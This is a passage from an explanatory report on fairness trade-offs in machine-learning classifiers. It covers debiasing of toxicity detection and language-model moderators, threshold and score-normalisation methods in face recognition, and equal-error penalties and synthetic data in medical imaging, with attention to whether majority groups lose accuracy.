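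Accuracy on white-aligned English fell from 77.2% to 73.6%, while accuracy on African American English rose only from 80.3% to 80.9%. White-aligned English was already classified less accurately, so the accuracy gap grew from about three points to seven. Iftimie and Zinn still count the result as progress, because normal tweets in the two dialects became more similar in how likely they were to be classified correctly. When they kept the original mix of categories, accuracy rose slightly for both dialects, but the gap in false positives remained.

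### Two measures for two errors

False positive and false negative rates depend on the threshold, which varies by platform. Borkan and colleagues therefore proposed measures that compare scores directly. These measures are based on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

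Two of their measures mix comments that mention a group with "background" comments that do not. BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative" and BNSP for "background negative, subgroup positive", where positive means toxic. These invented comments show what each measure compares when the group is white people.

| Measure | Toxic comment | Harmless comment | A low value warns of |
|---|---|---|---|
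| BPSN | "You are a brainless idiot" | "My grandmother was white" | Harmless mentions wrongly flagged |
| BNSP | "White people are all thieves" | "The bus was late again" | Abuse of the group missed |

If a classifier raises the score of every comment that contains "white", BPSN falls because the comment about the grandmother may score higher than the insult. BNSP rises because abuse of white people becomes easier to separate from ordinary comments. Lowering those scores has the opposite effect. Shifting one group's scores therefore improves one measure and worsens the other, while a better classifier can improve both.

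Borkan and colleagues used the measures to compare two versions of Perspective API. The newer version's training data included extra harmless comments containing identity words that had mostly appeared in toxic comments. On simple sentences built from templates, BPSN rose from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual", while BNSP stayed at 1.0 for both. On real comments, the improvement was mostly in short ones, which had received most of the extra data, and results for comments of all lengths changed much less.

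### Reweighting and group DRO on Civil Comments

In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) compared standard training, reweighting and group DRO on 200,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset. Each group combined the first identity a comment mentioned with the comment's label. Reweighting improved BPSN for all eight identities and lowered BNSP wherever the test set had enough toxic comments to measure it.

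| Identity mentioned | Test comments | BPSN, standard → reweighted | BNSP, standard → reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 146 | 0.764 → 0.822 | Not measured |
| White | 276 | 0.780 → 0.884 | 0.948 → 0.830 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.801 → 0.917 | Not measured |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.823 → 0.910 | Not measured |
| Male | 506 | 0.865 → 0.925 | 0.964 → 0.857 |
| Female | 566 | 0.880 → 0.940 | 0.954 → 0.852 |
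| Christian | 474 | 0.912 → 0.972 | 0.951 → 0.831 |

After reweighting, harmless comments that mentioned white people scored above toxic background comments about 12% of the time, down from about 22%. But toxic comments that mentioned white people scored below harmless background comments about 17% of the time, up from about 5%. The ranking of toxic and harmless comments within each identity group did not improve, so reweighting mostly shifted scores between groups. Overall AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.926. Group DRO made smaller changes for most groups and had an overall AUC of 0.928.

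Comments that mention white people were among those the classifier handled worst before debiasing. Their BPSN was the second lowest of the eight groups, and their error rate at a threshold of 0.5 was almost 20 points above that of background comments, the widest gap of any group. As in the WILDS data, the well-served majority consists of comments that mention no identity, so a loss for that majority does not mean a loss for white people. White people benefit when the classifier flags fewer harmless comments about them, and are harmed when it misses more abuse of them.

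The gains in ranking did not carry over to decisions at the 0.5 threshold. The error gap between comments that mention white people and background comments was 19.9 points with standard training, 21.7 with reweighting and 20.5 with group DRO. Both methods narrowed the gap by two to four points for comments about Muslims and about gay people.

Both methods also made the scores less reliable as probabilities. Calibration error is the average difference between a classifier's scores and the actual rates of toxicity. In a well-calibrated classifier, about 80% of the comments that score 0.8 are toxic. The error was 0.013 with standard training, 0.042 with reweighting and 0.134 with group DRO. Group DRO nearly closed the calibration gap between groups, but it did so by worsening calibration almost everywhere. The error rose from 0.010 to 0.118 on background comments and from about 0.09 to 0.13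 on comments that mention white people.

Poor calibration matters when a platform sends uncertain cases to human moderators. With standard training, the error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75% when the classifier labeled only the 70% of comments on which it was most confident. With group DRO, the error rate rose as the classifier abstained on more of the comments on which it was least confident.

Reweighting and group DRO also gave some harmless comments scores above 0.99, which standard training never did in the three identity groups that Surana examined. Reweighting did this to 3.8% of harmless comments that mention white people, 2.5% of those that mention Muslims and 4.3% of those that mention gay people. The comment "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" scored 0.68 with standard training, 0.99 with reweighting and 0.98 with group DRO. A platform that automatically removes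 only the highest-scoring comments would delete such comments without review.

Those shares correspond to only about seven, five and four comments, so the rates are uncertain. Other groups were smaller still, with just 83 test comments for Jewish people. Surana used DistilBERT, a small 2019 language model, and larger models could behave differently. Group DRO ended with 83% of its weight on comments that mention no identity, so it probably did not focus on the worst-served groups as intended.

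### Language models as moderators

Platforms are now turning to general-purpose language models, which can apply a written policy without training on labelled comments. A prompt can change the models' decisions, but it can also move errors from one group to another.

A useless classifier can easily treat groups equally. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) gives results for 56 older language models on 2,000 comments, half of which mention Black people and half white people. One model, OPT-66B, flagged the two halves at rates 0.2 percentage points apart but was right on 29.5% of the comments. Since 29.4% of the comments are toxic, it probably called almost everything toxic.

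Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves to express pride or closeness, are a harder test. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models on 300 posts labelled by members of the affected communities. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use. Adding a sentence to the policy of Google's ShieldGemma to allow reclaimed uses lowered the average probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed slurs and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The change greatly improved recognition of reclaimed uses, but mostly by making the model more lenient, which raises the risk of missing real abuse. The sample is small, and the models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old.

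More detailed instructions can reduce both errors. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) gave three newer models a hate-speech policy and tested them on HateXplain, a set of social media posts. Of the non-hateful posts that mentioned one of eight groups, the models labelled 41–55% as hate speech. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the rate was 61% for posts about African people, 44% for posts about white people and 14% for posts about women, although the figure for white people comes from only nine posts.

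Badhe and Tiwari then used a stronger model to write ten rules from 480 labelled examples. The rules list exceptions, such as friendly uses of slang, before violations, and each rule states when it does not apply. On HateXplain, Flash-Lite's false positive rate on posts about the eight groups fell from 40.9% to 16.8%, and its accuracy on all posts rose from 60.2% to 68.6%. Its F1 score for hate speech also rose, from 72.0% to 77.4%, so the model did not simply become more lenient.

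The trade-off returned with a cruder method, a plain list of rules written only from the model's mistakes. It cut the false positive rate to 7.3%, but F1 for hate speech fell to 57.7% and accuracy to 58.8%. Even the better method increased false positives on Social Bias Frames, a dataset with many implied insults, where the original prompt had mostly missed hate speech. The new rules raised accuracy from 73.1% to 80.0%, but the false positive rate on posts about the tracked groups rose from 7.4% to 18.5%. That is a rise from two to five of 27 posts, too few to establish the size of the increase. Badhe and Tiwari used Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 only to write rules, so they did not test how well the strongest models would moderate.

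## Face recognition

Jeon and colleagues listed face recognition among the areas where debiasing could harm the majority, but the evidence that it does is limited. In small experiments, the best-served group usually either loses a point or two of accuracy or gains along with the other groups, and several studies report only average accuracy and the gap between groups. Tests of commercial products show large differences between groups, but not whether any vendor tried to remove them.

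### Recognising a person and guessing an attribute

Face recognition software checks whether two photographs show the same person. In verification, it makes one comparison, such as between a traveller at a passport gate and their passport photograph. In identification, it compares one photograph with a whole collection, or gallery, as in a police search. Attribute classifiers predict traits such as gender or hair colour without identifying anyone. The CelebA classifiers that lost accuracy under equal-error constraints or group DRO were attribute classifiers, so they are weak evidence about face recognition.

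In face recognition, the majority is the group with the most training photographs. Race and gender do not predict whether two photographs show the same person, so no face is a majority example in the way that a landbird on land is. *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports that most large datasets consist mainly of white people.

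### Two errors and one threshold

Face recognition software uses a network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, computes a similarity score from two such lists, and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. The false match rate is the share of impostor pairs (photographs of two different people) that score above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of genuine pairs (two photographs of one person) that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. A single percentage therefore cannot describe a system's accuracy, as Patrick Grother, who runs the tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018).

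A single threshold can produce different error rates for different groups because their scores differ. If a network is worse at telling members of one group apart, impostor pairs from that group score higher and more of them pass. Scores for genuine pairs can also differ between groups. Linghu and colleagues note that two photographs of the same African person usually score lower than two of the same white person.

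Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10. Genuine pairs average 75 in both groups, but impostor pairs average 20 in group A and 25 in group B. With a shared threshold of 53, group B's false match rate is about five times group A's. The operator can equalise the rates by giving each group its own threshold.

| Thresholds | False matches per 100,000 impostor pairs, A / B | False non-match rate, A / B |
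|---|---|---|
| 53 for both | 48 / 256 | 1.4% / 1.4% |
| 50 for A, 55 for B | 135 / 135 | 0.6% / 2.3% |
| 53 for A, 58 for B | 48 / 48 | 1.4% / 4.5% |

In both cases, group B has fewer false matches but more false non-matches, meaning the system fails to recognise its members more often. The effect on group A depends on the threshold the operator chooses for it. Lowering A's threshold to 50 almost triples its false matches and more than halves its false non-matches. Leaving it at 53 changes nothing for A, but B's false non-match rate then triples.

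### Changing the scores after comparison

Score normalisation adjusts the scores and keeps a single threshold. One version subtracts the average impostor score for a person's group and divides by the standard deviation. In the example, a raw score of 50 in group A and one of 55 in group B both become 3, so a shared threshold of 3 gives the same results as the second row of the table.

Linghu and colleagues tested nine score-normalisation methods on five networks, and overall performance hardly changed in most cases. For one strong network, normalising against impostors from the same ethnic group lowered the share of genuine pairs accepted from 96.80% to 96.76%. A measure of how far the worst group's two error rates exceed the typical ones, where 1 means no difference, improved from 1.93 to 1.62. Methods that aligned only the impostor scores narrowed the gap in false matches but widened the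 gap in false non-matches. The main results combine all groups, so they could hide a loss for the best-served group.

Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020) give figures for each group in *Post-comparison mitigation of demographic bias in face recognition using fair score normalization*. Their method uses no demographic labels. It sorts faces into 100 clusters of similar network outputs and finds a threshold for each cluster that gives a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. It then shifts each score by the average difference between the global threshold and the two faces' cluster thresholds. If the global threshold is 0.60 and both faces come from a cluster with a threshold of 0.50, a score of 0.55 becomes 0.65 and counts as a match.

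These are some of their results for FaceNet, an older recognition network, on three collections of photographs.

| Collection and group | False non-match rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ColorFeret, white (best served) | 10.9% | 12.8% |
| ColorFeret, Black | 24.9% | 23.6% |
| ColorFeret, Asian | 31.8% | 25.5% |
| Morph, men (best served) | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Morph, women | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Adience, women (best served) | 38.4% | 28.2% |
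| Adience, men | 51.3% | 26.0% |

White people were the subjects of 63% of the ColorFeret photographs, and their false non-match rate rose by 1.9 percentage points after debiasing, a relative increase of almost 18%. This is the clearest loss for a majority in these experiments, although the rate for the whole collection fell from 14.6% to 13.4%. Results improved for both genders on Morph and Adience, and men overtook women on Adience.

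The method did less well when Linghu and colleagues retested it on newer networks. In most tests on one dataset, it lowered the share of genuine pairs accepted. On another dataset, it raised the measure of ethnic differences for one network from 2.35 to 4.96.

### Changing the training data

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, trained networks on 5,000 people with 18 photographs each and tried 89 racial mixes. They tested each network on 6,000 pairs per race. The impostor pairs were chosen to look alike, so accuracy is low. Across three of the mixes, the share of African faces grew and the other three groups split the rest equally.

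| Test group | 25% African | 30% African | 40% African |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 71.68% | 73.00% | 74.53% |
| Asian | 71.70% | 71.77% | 71.85% |
| Caucasian (best served) | 80.68% | 79.32% | 80.33% |
| Indian | 75.25% | 75.15% | 75.57% |
| Mean | 74.83% | 74.81% | 75.57% |

Caucasian faces were recognized most accurately even when the training data were balanced. Raising the share of African faces to 30% lowered Caucasian accuracy by 1.4 points and raised African accuracy by 1.3, a change of about 80 test pairs for each group, while mean accuracy barely changed. The Caucasian loss may be mostly noise, though the changes look like a redistribution of accuracy. At 40% African faces, the Caucasian loss was only 0.4 points and the other three groups gained. Across twelve training mixes with almost identical numbers of Caucasian people, Caucasian accuracy ranged from 79.1% to 80.6%, a spread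 as large as the 1.4-point loss.

A more drastic change did clearly reduce accuracy on Caucasian faces. Networks trained only on Caucasian faces scored 89.1% on Caucasian faces and 71.5% on African ones. Networks trained only on African faces scored 82.4% on Caucasian faces, almost seven points lower, and 85.5% on African ones, 14 points higher. They were also slightly less accurate on Asian and Indian faces.

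Developers who can add data need not give up accuracy on majority groups to improve it for other groups. Gwilliam and colleagues found that adding photographs of people already in the dataset nearly always helped more than adding the same number of photographs of new people. When the extra photographs showed Caucasian people, accuracy improved about as much on African faces as on Caucasian ones.

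### Searching for a better network

The design of the network also affects the gap. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) trained 29 existing designs in 355 runs. For each photograph, they counted how many photographs of other people the network placed closer to it than another of the same person. They then calculated the rank disparity, which is the difference between the average counts for men and women. Finally, they used a program to search 729 variants of the best design, along with training settings, for networks with low error and low disparity.

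On VGGFace2, a large collection of face photographs, the best new network had an error of 3.66% and a disparity of 0.23, compared with 3.56% and 0.27 for the standard design it came from. Overall error therefore rose by 0.1 percentage points. The comparison does not report error by gender, so the error for the better-served gender could have risen somewhat more.

Dooley and colleagues report the accuracy and gender gap of networks from three search programs. Because the test set is balanced by gender, the error for each gender can be calculated from these figures. The network from their own program has an error of about 2.2% for the better-served gender and 5.2% for the worse-served one, compared with 2.9% and 6.7% for the second program's network and 8.9% and 17.5% for the third's. The network with the smallest gap was also the most accurate for both genders.

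An older debiasing method, which deliberately mislabels some training photographs of the better-served gender, reduces accuracy much more. On one of the new CelebA networks, it cut the disparity from 2.18 to 0.03 but raised the overall error from 3.25% to 5.20%. With equal numbers of men and women, at least one gender's error must have risen by 1.95 points or more, and most of the increase was probably for the gender whose photographs were mislabelled. On the standard VGGFace2 design, mislabelling raised the error from 3.56% to 5.87% and increased the disparity.

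### Disparity and accuracy in guessing gender

In *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems*, Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues (2025) tested 266 combinations of dataset, model design and loss function, but the task was to predict gender rather than identity. The larger models were generally more accurate and had smaller gaps between groups. Adding direct links between distant layers of the smallest model tended to raise accuracy for women and lower it for men.

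Whether accuracy was lower for men or for women also depended on the test photographs. The smallest model was less accurate for men on a set of Hollywood celebrities and less accurate for women on a set of cricketers, although both sets had equal numbers of men and women.

Jaiswal and colleagues also retrained a classifier that its developers had already debiased with a more balanced dataset. On the cricketers, accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.1% and the gap between genders fell from 16.4 to 12.8 points. These figures imply that accuracy fell from 99.9% to 99.5% for the better-served gender and rose from 83.5% to 86.7% for the other. On CelebA, the gap fell from 6.8 points to 0.8 and accuracy from 90.4% to 90.1%. If the same gender stayed ahead, it lost about three points and the other gained about three. Both results may overstate the benefit of retraining, because the table shows only the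 loss functions that worked best on each test set.

### The US government's tests

NIST tests finished algorithms that vendors submit. In 2019, it found that most of them performed differently across demographic groups. Singal reported in September 2026 that the newest verification results still show such differences (*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

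NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, reports false match rates from comparisons of high-quality portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. For each algorithm, NIST sets one threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000, then lists the lowest and highest rates among 50 groups and the ratio between them.

False match rates can differ greatly between demographic groups. Verihubs, an identity-verification company, cites an example from a 2022 NIST report in which the same threshold wrongly matched about one in 35 impostor pairs (photos of two different people) among Nigerian women aged 65 or older, but only one in 25,000 among Polish men aged 35 to 50. The first rate is roughly 700 times the second. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gives a milder example,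 in which the rate was 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men, 10 and 2.5 times the rate for white men. The association, which represents the industry, stresses that all these rates are low, but at 0.1%, a search of 10,000 similar people would still produce about ten false matches.

False non-matches and false matches have different causes, so correcting them need not reduce the majority's accuracy by the same amount. NIST attributes many differences in false non-matches to poor photography, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people or cameras at the wrong height for very tall or short people. Better cameras and lighting would fix these differences without reducing accuracy for anyone else. Differences in false matches persist even with perfect photographs and can come from training data that under-represent a group.

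The choice of threshold can also reverse a gap between groups. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), a think tank's defence of the best algorithms, notes that at least six of the most accurate identification algorithms had more false matches for Black men than for white men at one threshold and fewer at another.

NIST's tests do not show how a vendor trained its algorithm or whether it applied any debiasing. A new version may differ from the old one in its data, design and size, so a change in one group's errors may have several causes. Measuring how much accuracy the majority lost to debiasing would require a vendor to submit two versions, one debiased and one not, that were otherwise identical.

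NIST sets the threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000, which further complicates comparisons. If that rate covers the same comparisons as the group rates, one group's false match rate can fall only if another's rises. A majority group could then appear worse off when an algorithm improves, even if it had fewer false non-matches. The published tables don't show whether this happens, because NIST measures false non-matches on airport photographs with a stricter threshold.

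### Exchanging one error for the other

NIST warns that the relative importance of false matches and false non-matches depends heavily on the application. At a passport gate, a false non-match sends a genuine traveller to an officer or, at worst, gets them refused entry. A false match lets an impostor through, which harms the person whose identity was stolen or the public. In a police search, a false match can lead to the stop or arrest of an innocent person, while a false non-match leaves a suspect unidentified. One false match therefore cannot simply be counted as equal to one false non-match, and the two errors often harm different people.

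The number of errors of each type also depends on how many genuine and impostor pairs the system compares. Suppose an operator raises group B's threshold from 53 to 55 in the earlier example. At a gate that sees 100,000 genuine travellers from the group and 100 impostors, the change turns away about 890 more genuine travellers, or on average more than 7,000 for each additional impostor it stops. In 1,000 police searches of a gallery of 1,000 people from the group, the same change removes about 1,200 false matches. If half of the people sought are in the gallery, the system misses about four more of them.

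British police used a face search tool that was much more likely to produce false matches for some groups. In one test, at a lower threshold, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%.

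That fall in matches does not measure how many correct matches the police lost, because wrong matches disappeared too. Raising the threshold for everyone removes few false matches for white people, who had few to begin with, but can still remove correct ones. In a criminal search, those misses mainly harm victims and the public, and the white people whose photographs the police search are no worse off.

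## Medical imaging

Classifiers trained to detect disease in X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans often work worse for some groups of patients than for others. In chest X-ray experiments, penalties strong enough to equalise the groups' error rates made the classifier worse for every group, including the one they were meant to help. Other methods have narrowed the gaps within one hospital's data with little loss of overall accuracy, but published results rarely show the effect on the patients for whom the classifier worked best.

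### Missed disease and false alarms

A classifier that reads chest X-rays can miss a disease or report one that isn't there. In screening, missing a disease is normally the worse error, because it can delay treatment, sometimes dangerously. A false alarm usually causes the patient worry and further tests, and occasionally unnecessary treatment.

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on three large X-ray collections and on a fourth that combined several sources. The classifiers consistently missed disease more often in under-served patient groups.

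A classifier can miss disease more often in one group without being less accurate for that group. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 376,206 images from Boston, to train a standard classifier to recognise X-rays labelled "No Finding", meaning no sign of disease. With the same threshold for both groups, the classifier missed disease more often in Black patients than in white patients but gave Black patients fewer false alarms. Its AUROC (the measure called AUC in the toxicity research) and calibration did not differ significantly between the two groups.

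The classifier probably misses disease more often in Black patients because 44% of their images have no finding, compared with 35% of white patients' images. A calibrated classifier gives higher "No Finding" scores on average to the group with fewer recorded diseases, so a shared threshold also clears more of that group's sick patients. A stricter threshold for clearing Black patients would reduce missed disease and increase false alarms among them, without affecting white patients.

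The gap between age groups is harder to close because the classifier had a much lower AUROC for older patients. The best-served patients, those aged 18 to 40, account for 15% of the MIMIC-CXR images, while those aged 60 to 80 account for 39%. If debiasing by age made the classifier less accurate for the best-served patients, the loss would fall on a numerical minority.

### Penalties that made every group worse off

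Zhang and colleagues compared nine debiasing methods with standard training on MIMIC-CXR and on CheXpert, a Californian collection of 222,792 images. They trained classifiers to recognise "No Finding", a collapsed lung and a fracture, and compared groups by sex, age, and race and ethnicity.

For the worst-served group, no method did better than the simplest one, which was balancing the groups by resampling. Group DRO made no significant difference, and Just Train Twice tended to produce classifiers that were less accurate and less well calibrated.

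Three of the methods add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × difference between groups

One of the three methods penalises differences between groups in the average score, separately for healthy and sick patients. Another compares the groups' whole distributions of scores, and the third applies adversarial removal to the scores. The penalty weight, λ, sets how much a difference between groups matters compared with ordinary errors. With λ = 0, all three methods are the same as balancing.

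A classifier can lower a penalty on the gap between groups' average scores without learning anything. Suppose, for example, that healthy patients have an average "No Finding" score of 0.80 if they are young and 0.60 if they are old. Moving every score halfway towards 0.5 changes the averages to 0.65 and 0.55, which halves the gap but makes the scores less informative.

As Zhang and colleagues raised λ, the gaps between ethnic groups in both error rates shrank to zero. Any group that gained in one kind of accuracy lost in the other, and no group gained on any other measure. At high values of λ, AUROC fell sharply and calibration worsened for all groups. Zietlow and colleagues found similar levelling down on CelebA.

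If groups differ in how often they are ill, an imperfect classifier cannot be calibrated for each group and also give healthy patients the same average score in every group, and sick patients the same average score in every group. In MIMIC-CXR, 63% of the images of patients aged 18 to 40 have no finding, compared with 23% for patients over 80. A calibrated classifier's "No Finding" scores must therefore average 63% for the younger group and 23% for the older one. If healthy patients also have the same average score in both groups, and so do sick patients, those overall averages are possible only if every healthy patient scores 100% and every sick patient scores 0%.

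### Closing the gap within one hospital's data

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable result in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 settings for each method and three runs of each setting. They measured fairness by comparing how often a model missed disease in two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

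With standard training, the gap between age groups was as large as 30 percentage points, and for an enlarged heart it was 20 points. Group DRO and adversarial removal closed that gap while overall AUROC stayed about the same. Yang and colleagues found similar results on skin and eye images.

The fairer models did worse on other measures. In the "No Finding" task, models with a smaller gap in missed disease tended to have a larger gap in calibration. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. In this task and in detecting fluid around the lungs, another of the four tasks, fairer models also had lower F1 scores and lower average precision, which summarises how many of a classifier's positive answers are correct at different thresholds.

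### Why the two studies differ

Zhang and colleagues' penalties push the rates of both missed disease and false alarms towards equality across groups, but Yang and colleagues' main measure covers only missed disease. A model can close a gap in missed disease by giving one group more false alarms. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of disease in group A and 40% in group B. A lower threshold for group B could cut its missed disease to 20% while raising its false alarms from 10% to 25%. The AUROC within each group would not change, because it depends only on how the classifier ranks patients. The lower threshold would close the gap on Yang and colleagues' measure but open a new gap in false alarms, which Zhang and colleagues' penalties also target.

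The two research teams also looked at different models. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest AUROC for the worst-served group. This favoured weak penalties, which did little to close the gaps between groups, and the drop in performance appeared only when they plotted the results for stronger penalties. Yang and colleagues plotted all their models and drew a frontier through those with the smallest gap at each level of overall AUROC. Picking the best of many models can make a trade-off look milder than it would be for a developer who trains only a few.

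The overall AUROC can also hide a loss for patients aged 18 to 40, who account for only about 14% of the images in Yang and colleagues' version of MIMIC-CXR. Yang and colleagues found much the same pattern when they used the AUROC of the worst-served group instead, but that check cannot reveal a loss for the best-served group. They warn that enforcing equal error rates often levels down performance.

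### Moving to another hospital

Yang and colleagues then tested their models on five collections from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models with higher overall AUROC in Boston also had higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was positive but weak. The correlations ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs and age, to −0.50, for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race.

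Their analysis of a model moved from California to Boston shows how a gap between women and men can open. In California, the model missed disease almost equally often in both sexes, with a difference of 0.1 points. In Boston, the miss rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points. The model missed disease more often in both sexes, so men did not gain at women's expense.

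Yang and colleagues also compared eight criteria for choosing a model that would stay fair in a new hospital, using only data from the original one. They tested the criteria across 42 combinations of collection, task and patient grouping. Models whose internal representations contained the least information about age, sex or race had smaller gaps at new sites than models chosen for the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, adversarial removal of this information did best.

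The comparison included only models whose overall AUROC was close to that of the best standard model, which limits the overall loss but not the loss for any one group. Removing demographic information can also discard useful evidence. Sex, for example, affects breast cancer risk, and Yang and colleagues argue that a model should rely on such factors as much as their true effect justifies.

### Wrong labels

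A program extracted the labels in MIMIC-CXR from radiologists' reports. A radiologist on Zhang and colleagues' team reread 1,200 reports that the program had labelled "No Finding" and agreed with 64.1% of the labels, which means that about 430 of the reports described some abnormality.

The labels were about equally accurate for men and women and for different ethnic groups. They were least accurate for patients over 80 and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40, and the classifier's accuracy followed the same order. Part of the classifier's age gap may therefore come from the labels, so equalising the measured error rates could leave the true rates unequal.

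Wrong labels also make it hard to measure how much accuracy the best-served group loses through debiasing, because an apparent loss could be an improvement. The radiologist saw only the reports, and so could not catch mistakes that the original doctors made in reading the images.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the classifier's scores with hospital records. Calibration against the original labels did not differ significantly between groups. But among patients with the same "No Finding" score, those whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other" were more likely to die in hospital. A classifier can therefore look equally well calibrated for every group when tested against the labels, but not when tested against a more important outcome such as death.

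### Adding synthetic images

More varied training data could improve a classifier for the group it serves worst without making it worse for the others. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, produced such data with diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. They trained a diffusion model to create medical images for a given diagnosis and, in some experiments, a given group of patients, then trained a classifier on a mixture of real and synthetic images.

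For chest X-rays, the best training mixture was entirely synthetic. Ktena and colleagues trained the diffusion model on 201,055 X-rays from California and tested the classifier on 17,723 images from a different collection. Its average AUC over five conditions was 5.2% higher than the baseline classifier's, and the gap between the sexes fell by 44.6%, or 0.031.

These figures suggest that both sexes gained. The gap fell by 0.031, or 44.6%, which means it shrank from about 0.07 to 0.04. If the average AUC started at 0.70, it rose by about 0.036. Assuming the average lies midway between the two sexes, AUC would then have risen by about 0.02 for the better-served sex and 0.05 for the other.

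Synthetic images helped most where real ones were scarce. In an experiment on skin photographs, Ktena and colleagues kept no more than 100 training images of the under-represented sex. Synthetic images raised the share of high-risk conditions that the classifier detected by 27.3% relative to the baseline, and by 63.5% on photographs from Australia. With up to 1,000 images of that sex, performance declined slightly. They suggest that the classifier stopped relying on shortcuts that had worked on familiar data, a trade-off that also appears on the standard benchmarks.

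Dermatologists judged about half of the synthetic skin images good enough for a diagnosis. Their first diagnosis was right for 56% of the synthetic images and 54% of the real ones. Ktena and colleagues warn that a poor or biased generator could still worsen a classifier's bias, and that synthetic images should not replace efforts to collect real ones.

### Setting a minimum for every group

A developer can also require a minimum performance for each group instead of equal performance. For example, the classifier might have to detect at least 70% of the sick patients in every group. Levelling down doesn't help a classifier meet this rule, and a classifier that labels every patient healthy fails it.

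Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2026), in *OxEnsemble*, designed a method of this kind for small datasets:

1. Train 21 small classifiers on top of one shared, pretrained network, each on a different part of the data.
2. Adjust each classifier on the data it has not seen until it meets the minimum for every group.
3. Classify new images by majority vote.

The vote can improve on the individual classifiers. If three classifiers each detect 70% of sick patients and their errors are independent, a majority vote will detect 78.4%. If each detects fewer than half, voting lowers the detection rate. The classifiers in this method share a network, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent and the real gain will be smaller.

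Rystrøm and colleagues found the best accuracy each method reached at each minimum detection rate from 50% to 100%, and averaged these into a score. On Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs, standard training scored 51.3%, an ordinary ensemble 57.0% and their ensemble 67.7%. On HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, the scores were 65.7%, just under 70% and 71.1%, respectively.

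These scores combine all groups, so they don't show who receives the extra false alarms. A classifier that must detect more disease will usually flag more healthy people, including some in the groups that were already well served. Rystrøm and colleagues required nearly equal detection rates across racial groups on eye scans. Their method cut the gap in detection rates from 6% to less than 5% and lowered accuracy by less than one point compared with an ordinary ensemble.

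A minimum detection rate is also hard to verify for small groups. Suppose a group has 20 sick patients in the data used for adjustment and 20 in the test data. By Rystrøm and colleagues' formula, a developer would need a detection rate of about 76% on the adjustment data to be 95% confident of reaching 50% on the test data.

### Finding the cause before choosing the groups

A gap in accuracy between two groups of patients may come from something other than the characteristic that defines the groups. Alloula and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Balancing the numbers of men and women didn't help, because the model was relying on chest drains and heart monitor wires, which were not equally common in the two sexes. Once the test data were balanced for these objects, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

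Researchers recreated shortcut learning with chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. The classifier had to detect fluid around the lungs and could use the presence of a pacemaker as a shortcut. The link between pacemakers and fluid was stronger in one sex than in the other. A standard classifier was 89.8% accurate on data like its training data but only 65.9% accurate when pacemakers no longer predicted fluid.

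The table shows the results of debiasing with different groups, averaged over two methods (group DRO and resampling) and four datasets (X-rays, celebrity photographs, online comments and handwritten digits). The groups compared in each dataset are the two between which the researchers had created a gap, such as men and women in the X-rays. The test data contain no shortcut.

| Groups used for debiasing | Accuracy, worse-served group | Accuracy, better-served group |
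|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| The two groups with the gap | 69.4% | 76.6% |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 81.1% |
| Shortcut, label and the two groups | 79.2% | 81.2% |

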